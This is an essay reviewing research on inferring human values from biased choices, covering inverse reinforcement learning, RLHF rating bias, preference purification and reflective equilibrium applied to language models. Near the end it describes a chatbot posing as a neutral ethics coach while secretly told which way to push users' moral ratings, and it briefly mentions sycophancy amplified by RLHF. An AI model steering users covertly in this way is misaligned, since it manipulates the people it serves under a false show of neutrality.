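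The normative assumption is that a person's real values are the ones they have before an immediate reward tempts them. Someone else could argue that the person truly loves doughnuts and only thinks they ought to like the café. Evans and colleagues checked their model against human judgements, so it could at best reproduce the assumptions those people shared, and the people were almost evenly divided. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

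Knowing someone's bias can help an observer infer what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with rewards on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever they want, so their choice doesn't show which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the risk. But the observer can read this as a preference only after deciding that the person is over-optimistic and doesn't simply enjoy danger.

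### Learning the biases from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner (how a person turns goals into actions) along with the rewards. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that mistook this for a love of immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

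Shah and colleagues chose assumptions to get around the theorem. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because someone who always does the opposite of what they want could also satisfy it. They therefore also assumed either that the person comes close to doing what is best by their own values, or that the program is given what the person wants in some of the tasks.

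They tested these methods on simulated people moving around small mazes with rewards in some squares. The table shows the results for a simulated person who gives in to temptation without foreseeing it. The middle column is the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the values the program inferred. The last column is how often the program correctly predicted the simulated person's moves in new mazes.

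| Method | Reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assume rationality with random noise | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn both, starting from a near-rational planner | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn both, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The last method predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about values, as the theorem would lead one to expect. How well a model predicts choices can therefore be a poor measure of how well it captures human values.

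Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people, the two methods that learned the planner under a further assumption collected 89.5 and 86.4 percent of the reward, compared with 67.0 percent when assuming perfect rationality and 79.7 percent when assuming noisy rationality. But the learned planner was a neural network, which only approximates good planning. For a perfectly rational person, using an exact planner raised the figure from about 87 to 98.1 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the losses from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

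In the disease problem, the assumption that people are close to rational favours the explanation that the person values the wording itself. Of the five explanations, this is the only one in which the person always picks the better option. A developer who wants a different answer would have to add the assumption that wording cannot matter to people. Most developers would readily add it, but it is a further normative assumption.

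### How wrong can the assumption be?

No simple model of human behaviour is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much error the standard models can tolerate. A program that assumes people always choose the best action is not guaranteed to find their values if they ever choose otherwise.

A less strict model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better actions more often. A program that uses this model can still find the best course of action for someone who doesn't fit it, as long as that person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. But if the program must rank all courses of action correctly, the model can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are.

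Even the weaker normative assumption, that people mostly do what is best by their own values, can fail because of framing. If someone's values do not depend on how a choice is worded, but they usually take the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, then under one of the wordings they usually choose the option they value less. The assumption also fails for the daily smoker who wants to quit, an example from Evans and colleagues.

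In all the standard models, even a small mistake about how much people discount the future can lead to wrong conclusions about what they value. Suppose someone takes $100 today over $150 in a year. If they value money a year away at half its amount, the $150 is worth $75 to them and the choice makes sense. A program that assumes they value it at nine-tenths will calculate $135 and wrongly infer that they have some other reason to want today's payment. Skalse and Abate required exact agreement about which plans are best, but they expect that small mistakes about discounting would usually do limited harm.

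Other researchers get positive results by assuming more about the person or trying to infer less. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers choices between two options under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may be healthy. It gives conditions under which an observer can work out how a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other, even if the person does not choose optimally, but it assumes that the person has a fixed trade-off between them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning, and assumes that their choices eventually become about as good as the best available. In general, an observer can then infer only which action a person prefers in each situation, not how the person ranks the others.

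### Biased ratings and deliberate tests

The problem also affects the training of language models. When people compare pairs of answers, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how good people will think an answer is. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is:

chance = σ(β × (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the real values of the answers to that person, σ converts the result to a probability, as in Huang's formula, and β measures how reliably people choose the better answer. Developers normally use one value of β for everyone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) adjusts β for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the choice, and β is then set to σ(k × (θ − D)). With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that is 10 percent likely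 to be biased gets a β of 0.98. A choice that is 90 percent likely to be biased gets a β of 0.02 and barely affects the training.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biases. In one well-known example, people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method made the trained model more likely to choose the unbiased answer, even when three-quarters of the simulated ratings favoured the biased one.

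The method assumes that people have true preferences beneath the biased ones, and that the language model can recognise a biased choice. The second assumption is reasonable for the bank teller problem, where probability theory supplies the right answer. It is much less reasonable for a rater who takes the sure option in the disease problem, because a careful person could also choose it, and a single comparison cannot show whether the wording affected the choice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related distinction. A reward that favours wrong answers is a design mistake if a program can check whether answers are correct, but if the reward comes from people's preferences, a lean in one direction merely reflects what those people preferred.

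An adviser could also test its users instead of just watching them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options that may or may not pay off, like slot machines. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. Suppose a machine pays half the time and the user mistakes 40 percent of losses for wins. To the user, the machine then seems to pay 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70 percent of the time. A user who misjudges every machine in this way will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose machines pay as often as this user's seem to. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish the two from their choices, however long they watch.

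The observer can do better with confirmation bias, in which users dismiss losses more readily the more they trust a machine. If the observer secretly makes a trusted machine produce a long run of losses, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will probably keep playing. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on what the user believes. For example, a user who overlooks some wins but no losses will give up on the machine, as an unbiased user would.

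This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the policy in their theorem already includes what a person would do after a run of losses. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that users want payoffs and that the bias takes a particular form. A user who simply liked playing the machine would keep playing too. The test also requires an adviser to make its user lose on purpose, which many users would resent.

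### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

All these methods look for values that biases have hidden or distorted, but economists have argued about whether such values exist. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler want policies to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the search for such choices preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

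In one experiment, students put a price on a coffee mug. Those who already had the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while those who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems unreasonable, but it doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive one by accident has failed to get what they wanted. There is no comparable standard for judging which price for the mug is mistaken.

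Their main example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. But if his reasoning doesn't settle how to weigh pleasure against health, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. So even with perfect reasoning, his choice may still depend on the display.

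Joe may also see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options, much as someone might care about the wording in the disease problem. Hausman can reply that a cake's position should not affect how good it is. Infante and colleagues grant this, but it doesn't determine whether Joe should have the cake or the fruit.

A person who changes their mind after careful thought seems to offer better evidence of an underlying preference. The statistician Leonard Savage did so in 1954, over four gambles that the economist Maurice Allais had devised. Savage described them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

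| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Savage did too, although this broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. The gambles within each pair pay differently only on the first 11 tickets, and on those tickets the two pairs are identical. Savage asked himself what he would want if he knew that one of those tickets would be drawn. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said that he seemed to have "corrected an error".

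Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reflection, but doubt that it revealed a preference he already had. He trusted his feeling about the 11 tickets more than his feelings about the original gambles, but another thoughtful person might not. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side.

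*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This avoids the odd psychology, but consistency alone still does not determine which of the two prices for the mug to keep.

Work on AI has raised similar doubts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people often construct their preferences instead of having them ready for a program to discover. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers who collect training data often make people choose between options those people cannot rank, so the data record preferences that the people did not have.

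If Infante and colleagues are right, the five explanations of the disease problem omit the possibility that the person cares about the lives but has no settled preference between the sure option and the gamble. No normative assumption could help an adviser find a preference that doesn't exist. Sometimes, though, somebody has to decide, as when a doctor is treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about treatments. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor build a consistent set of preferences from those answers, which they call regularisation, as long as nobody claims that these were the patient's true preferences. An adviser could do the same for the disease problem, but it would have to tell the user that the consistency came from its method.

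## Can a person's own values serve as the standard?

An adviser could try to hold people to their own moral premises instead of choosing premises for them. In the doctoral philosophy dissertation *Subjective Moral Biases & Fallacies*, Herman (2019) looked for a moral counterpart to the cognitive biases that psychologists study. One example is a committed anti-racist's tendency to discriminate without noticing. Herman's shorter paper, *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing*, develops a definition of such errors in stages.

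### Failing by one's own standards

Herman's first example is Rachael, who opposes racial discrimination and has to choose between two job applicants, Katie, who is white, and Shauntel, who is Black. Rachael would pick Shauntel if she didn't know their races. But she unconsciously associates Black people with bad traits, and she follows her intuition and hires Katie. By Herman's first definition, an act is a subjective moral error if it frustrates the agent's moral ends, meaning what the agent is morally committed to achieving. Rachael wants to treat people of all races equally, so hiring Katie is an error by her own standards.

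Herman does not claim that right and wrong depend on what each person believes, though the word "subjective" may suggest it. A researcher can study how well people live up to their own morality without thinking that all moralities are equally good, just as a researcher can measure how much happiness a policy produces without being a utilitarian.

The first definition fails when someone has a false belief. Justine wants murderers executed and innocent people spared. She wrongly believes that Iona is a murderer, so executing Iona becomes one of her moral ends. Sentencing Iona to death would serve that end, so it would not be an error under this definition.

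Herman borrows a solution from theories about reasons for action. In an example adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a thirsty man wants to drink a glass of clear liquid, not knowing that it is gasoline. To explain why he has no reason to drink it, some philosophers ask what he would want if he were fully informed and rational. Herman applies the same test to Justine. If she were fully informed and rational, she would know that Iona is innocent and would not want her executed, so the sentence is an error after all.

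### Who designs the ideal self?

Besides knowing the facts, the ideal self might be calm, compassionate, impartial or free of contradictory preferences. Firth gave his ideal observer one fixed list of qualities, but Herman worries that a fixed list would hold some people to values they reject. For example, some people consider loyalty to their own group a virtue, but an ideal self with the greatest possible loyalty would be a poor guide for people who think such loyalty has no moral authority.

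Herman's answer adapts two-tier internalism, the philosopher Connie Rosati's 1996 account of a person's good. On the first tier, what is good for you depends on what an idealised version of you would want. On the second, you also determine which changes make that version an improvement. Under Herman's final definition, an act is therefore a subjective moral error if it frustrates the moral ends you would have if you were idealised in the ways you regard as morally authoritative.

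People can also choose the idealisations badly, for instance under hypnosis. If we let an idealised person choose them, we would need another idealised person to decide how to idealise the first, and so on for ever. Rosati stops this regress by asking what the person would choose under ordinary optimal conditions, and Herman follows her. But somebody still has to say which ordinary conditions are optimal. Hardly anyone would object to requiring that the person be awake and sober. Requiring calm is more debatable because, as Herman points out, reducing people's passions might weaken what drives their moral preferences.

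An adviser would also have to ask users which idealisations they accept, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring them from choices alone. Rachael would presumably say she wants to know the relevant facts and wants race to play no part. The adviser could then show her the applications without names or photographs and see whether she still prefers Katie. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would apply the values that users enter, whereas one built on Herman's definition could also tell users that some of those values rest on a mistake. Herman admits that nobody has yet worked out how to measure an ideal self's moral ends.

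### Three ways out of a circle

Suppose the user agrees that an ideal self should have coherent preferences. Sometimes that only means clarifying a vague view, such as how much equality matters compared with liberty. Herman gives a harder example, in which someone ranks avoiding harm above liberty, liberty above fairness, and fairness above avoiding harm. These preferences form a circle, and reversing any one of them would break it:

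| Preference reversed | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm over liberty | Liberty, fairness, avoiding harm |
| Liberty over fairness | Fairness, avoiding harm, liberty |
| Fairness over avoiding harm | Avoiding harm, liberty, fairness |

Suppose a school must choose between three rules for an outbreak of illness: one that prevents the most harm, one that leaves families the most freedom, and one that treats everyone most equally. If a person's preferences among these three values run in a circle, reversing any one preference makes them consistent. Each value comes first in one of these repairs and last in another, so an adviser could recommend any of the rules to this person and call it coherent. Choosing the repair that changes least does not help, because each one keeps two of the three original preferences.

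One way to break the tie is to favour second-order preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. A person may want liberty to matter less to them than it does, much as a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. Another way is to favour preferences that come from careful thought over those that come from a quick reaction. Herman calls the first approach attractive, but notes that a preference can be strong, and held for its own sake, even if no second-order preference supports it. Removing such a preference could leave the person with someone else's morality.

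The best reply is that an adviser shouldn't choose the repair. It should first check that the circle is real, because the person may have been thinking of free speech in one comparison and criminal trials in another, and values can reasonably rank differently in different settings. If the circle remains, the adviser can ask which of the three preferences the person is least sure about. This works well when one is clearly weaker. If all three feel equally firm, the person's own values don't determine an order, and any order the adviser supplies comes from the adviser.

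### An ideal self the user wouldn't recognise

Idealisation has to change people enough to correct their mistakes, but if it changes them too much, the resulting values are no longer theirs. Philosophers call this problem alienation. Suppose a mother puts her own children first. If we make her ideal self perfectly impartial, it may tell her to spend her children's school fees on strangers, and she could fairly object that this is what some other woman would want.

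Rosati's second tier blocks this particular result, since the mother can refuse to treat impartiality as an improvement. But she could also accept every step and still be appalled by the result. She might agree that it would be better to know more about poverty, imagine other people's suffering more vividly, and make her principles consistent, and then discover that she would give away the house if she changed in all these ways.

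Surprise alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. The man with the glass of gasoline would be surprised too, but he would see the point as soon as someone told him what was in the glass, and he would be grateful. An adviser could test the mother in a similar way by taking her through the steps one at a time and letting her stop at any of them. If she understands the reasons and still rejects the conclusion, either she was wrong to accept one of the steps or she is failing to live up to her values, and Herman's definition gives no way to tell which.

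An adviser that skipped the conversation would also face a practical problem, because it would have to predict how a particular person's views would change on reflection. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with matched human participants and found significant differences between simulated and real opinions for some of the models. The fit got worse as the simulated opinions moved away from the person's starting views, as they would in a simulation of the person's ideal self. The errors may also compound over a longer simulation.

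### The consistent bigot

A manager in Rachael's position might instead believe that white applicants deserve to come first. If he hires Katie because she is white, he acts on his values. But if he meets Shauntel, likes her and gives her the job on impulse, he makes an error by Herman's definition, provided that his racism would survive idealisation. If he made such errors systematically, they would count as a bias, and removing it would mean helping him to discriminate more reliably.

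A defender of this standard can reply that few real bigots' views would meet it. Racist views usually rest on false claims about how people of other races behave, and an ideal self that knew the relevant facts would not believe those claims. Many bigots also hold principles about merit or decency that their conduct breaks. I think this reply covers a lot of actual prejudice, and an adviser would be worth having even if it only exposed that prejudice.

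But it is a prediction about people, and there may be exceptions. In 1963 the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi so committed to his ideals that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish. Correcting his facts and swapping the roles would not change his mind. The two-tier view makes this problem slightly worse, because someone like him can refuse to treat compassion as an improvement.

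Herman can accept all this, having promised only to measure how well people follow their own morality. A developer who has to release an adviser to the public needs more than that. Giubilini and Savulescu would add filters that experts choose. Snoswell and colleagues want users and communities to be able to steer a model towards their own moral outlook, but only within commonsense bounds. Of the 69 studies they surveyed, 13 tested whether models could be steered in this way. Limits like these are easy to defend and would stop an adviser from helping the manager, but their authority comes from something other than his values.

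### Rawls's two-way adjustment

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known method for working out one's own values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. John Rawls, who named it, described it in 1971. A person starts with moral judgements, looks for principles that would explain them, and, when a judgement and a principle conflict, revises whichever seems less secure.

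A transplant surgeon might start by thinking that younger patients should come first. She then meets a case in which the older patient would live longer with the kidney. She judges that this patient should have it, so she changes her principle to favour whoever would gain the most years. But she notices that the new principle always puts people with certain disabilities at the back of the queue. She could accept that, or add a second principle that gives weight to waiting time. In a narrow equilibrium, she would stop once her principles matched her initial judgements, with a few irregularities smoothed out. In a wide equilibrium, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant knowledge from other subjects. For example, she might learn that poor patients have shorter life expectancies because of worse care, and rethink the whole approach.

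Rawls allowed only "considered judgements" into this process, which are those a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also excluded hesitant judgements. Most of these conditions are sensible, but they amount to a theory of what distorts moral judgement, and the surgeon has to accept that theory before she begins.

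The theory is also open to dispute. Someone who is upset by an injustice may see it more clearly than a calm bystander. Slaves stand to gain a great deal from abolition, so a strict rule against interested judges would exclude the people who know most about slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example against the rule about hesitation. A person with far-right commitments may feel some pull towards equality and liberty but have little confidence in it. Throwing out hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might have changed this person's mind.

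The philosopher David Lewis preferred to let all opinions in and sort them out along the way. On this version, the surgeon can learn about framing effects from psychology partway through and discount her judgements accordingly. But this postpones the question of what counts as distortion. Critics such as Peter Singer complain that a method that can absorb any criticism in this way is close to empty. T. M. Scanlon replied that it does exclude the idea that one class of judgements is justified in advance or should be left out from the start. That is a fair defence of the method as a way of running an argument, but it doesn't tell an adviser which judgements to discount.

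Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added a rule that helps with circularity by saying that background theories should have some support apart from the judgements they are meant to back up. For example, a utilitarian might reject the intuition against pushing a man off a bridge on the grounds that emotion distorts judgement, but believe this mainly because emotion leads people away from utilitarianism. Under Daniels's rule, this argument would not count as extra support for utilitarianism.

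### Beliefs that fit together and are all wrong

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs coherent gives no reason to think they are true, unless some of them were credible to begin with. A novel can be coherent without being true. Someone who was certain that random killing is a duty could adjust all their other views to fit and would reach equilibrium.

Defenders answer that everyone has to start from what they already believe and improve it piece by piece. A scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism could follow every laboratory procedure and still reach absurd conclusions, but nobody thinks this refutes science. Brandt's critics can add that a person who has considered many principles and objections is usually better placed than one who has considered none.

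I find this convincing as a reply to people who want a method with guaranteed starting points, because no such method is available. But the comparison with science is weaker than it looks. A creationist has to account for fossils, which don't depend on anyone's religious upbringing, while someone who believes in random killing faces only other moral judgements, which they can also reject.

Two people may also reach different equilibria, and Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different ones depending on the course of their reflection. Scanlon suggests going back to the point where two people's reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision there. An adviser could help by recording every revision and the reason for it, but deciding which revision was better requires another moral judgement.

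### Fitting a line through intuitions

Beckstead's thesis, *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future* (2013), suggests treating intuitions more like noisy measurements than fixed points. As *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics* explains, it compares choosing a moral theory to fitting a curve to scattered data. A curve that passes through every point will follow the errors as well as the pattern, so a simpler curve that misses some points may be closer to the truth. If intuitions are like that, a theory can be right even if it clashes with a few of them, and the more biased we expect intuitions to be, the less a clash should count against the theory.

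To see what this can and cannot do, suppose the true badness of a certain harm is two points per victim. One group of judges makes only random errors. A second group makes the same errors but also dislikes the culprit, and so adds three points to every score. We then fit a straight line to each group's scores, choosing the line with the smallest total squared error.

| Victims | True badness | First group's score | First group's line | Second group's score | Second group's line |
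|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 7.8 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 9.6 | 12 | 12.6 |

In the first group, individual scores are off by as much as a full point, but the line is never more than 0.4 points from the truth because fitting has removed most of the random error. In the second group, the line is about three points too high throughout. Both lines fit their own scores equally well, so no one could detect this error from the second group's data alone.

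Beckstead knows that bias needs separate treatment, and recommends being especially suspicious of intuitions that fit a known pattern of bias. That is good advice once someone has identified the pattern, but to identify this one we would need scores from people who don't dislike the culprit, and the premise that the culprit's popularity is irrelevant. The method also assumes that moral truth is fairly simple, whereas W. D. Ross, who gave no rule for ranking duties, would have expected a much more irregular curve.

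### Language models in search of equilibrium

Researchers have started to build versions of these methods into language models. A model that learns from many people's writing can pick up contradictions like the one among the three doctors. In an early attempt to address this, Betz and Richardson (2022) trained a model on its own answers, using a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium, and its beliefs became less incoherent.

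In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ask why making a model more coherent can also make it more accurate. In their procedure, the model starts with an answer to every question, then repeatedly picks a question at random and answers it again given all its other answers. Related methods have matched the results of training on correct answers, without outside feedback. Qiu and colleagues trace the improvement to what the model learned in its original training.

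One of their results makes the dependence exact. It covers a model that has N correct answers to learn from and is trained to balance accuracy on those against coherence overall. Let L be the number of bits (ones and zeros) needed to write out all the right answers in a code based on the original model's expectations. The less the model expects those answers, the larger L is. With probability 1 − δ:

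accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ))/N), where G = 2L + log₂ e

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the model is guaranteed to be right at least 90 percent of the time if L is 20, but only 55 percent if L is 500. The real accuracy could be higher, and Qiu and colleagues stress that a worst-case guarantee doesn't show that their method beats others in practice.

This is Brandt's objection in mathematical form. Coherence is a good guide only if the starting beliefs already lean towards the truth. If the training text is full of a shared prejudice, the prejudiced answers may fit together best. The formula also needs N correct answers, and there is no agreed set of these for disputed moral questions.

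Other work borrows Rawls's idea more loosely. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) maps his method onto the training of language models, including a first step that removes judgements people make in haste, under duress or out of self-interest. In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Tennant and colleagues (2026) propose a similar process for conflicts such as those between a doctor's professional duties and ordinary morality. Some principles would take priority over others, and the system would adjust its output until the conflict was small enough. They warn that this only resembles reflective equilibrium, because a program that optimises a fixed goal does not reconsider it.

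A more modest task is to check judgements against principles someone has already stated. *Reflect* (2026) tested a method for this on three families of models, using principles the models had not been trained to follow. A language model graded how well each answer followed the principles, and its grades were reasonably consistent with those of 50 people. This is encouraging for an adviser meant to tell Rachael whether a decision fits her principles. But the researchers supplied the principles, and the grades measured only whether answers followed them.

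Models may not apply principles consistently themselves. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to reason within one school of ethics at a time (duty-based, utilitarian or virtue ethics). Each model answered three versions of the same scenario. Language-model agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements about what is required, allowed or forbidden, and the researchers checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78 percent, depending on the school and the scenario. Some of the contradictions may be justified, because the versions raised slightly different moral tensions, and larger models might do better. Still, a model that can't reason consistently from one set of principles is poorly suited to telling users when they have departed from their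 own.

Designers also disagree about whether an adviser should keep to the user's values. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), a study with 360 participants, compared several personalities for a moral assistant. It found a "Virtue Exemplar" the most suitable overall, ahead of a Socratic questioner, and recommends it as the default. It also recommends that assistants aim for "elevation" by revealing users' blind spots and promoting higher moral reasoning. Judging which reasoning is higher requires a standard, and on Rosati's view the user would first have to accept that standard.

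Even an adviser that only asks questions can influence what a user concludes. Teng and colleagues instructed the chatbot that changed people's moral ratings to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position". They gave it the goal of making the user's rating more justified and more reflective, but also told it which way to push. To the user, such a conversation could feel like working out their own values. One safeguard would be to take the user through the same cases again some weeks later, in a different order and with a different model choosing the questions. If the user arrived at different principles, they would know that at least one of the conversations had not simply uncovered what they already valued.
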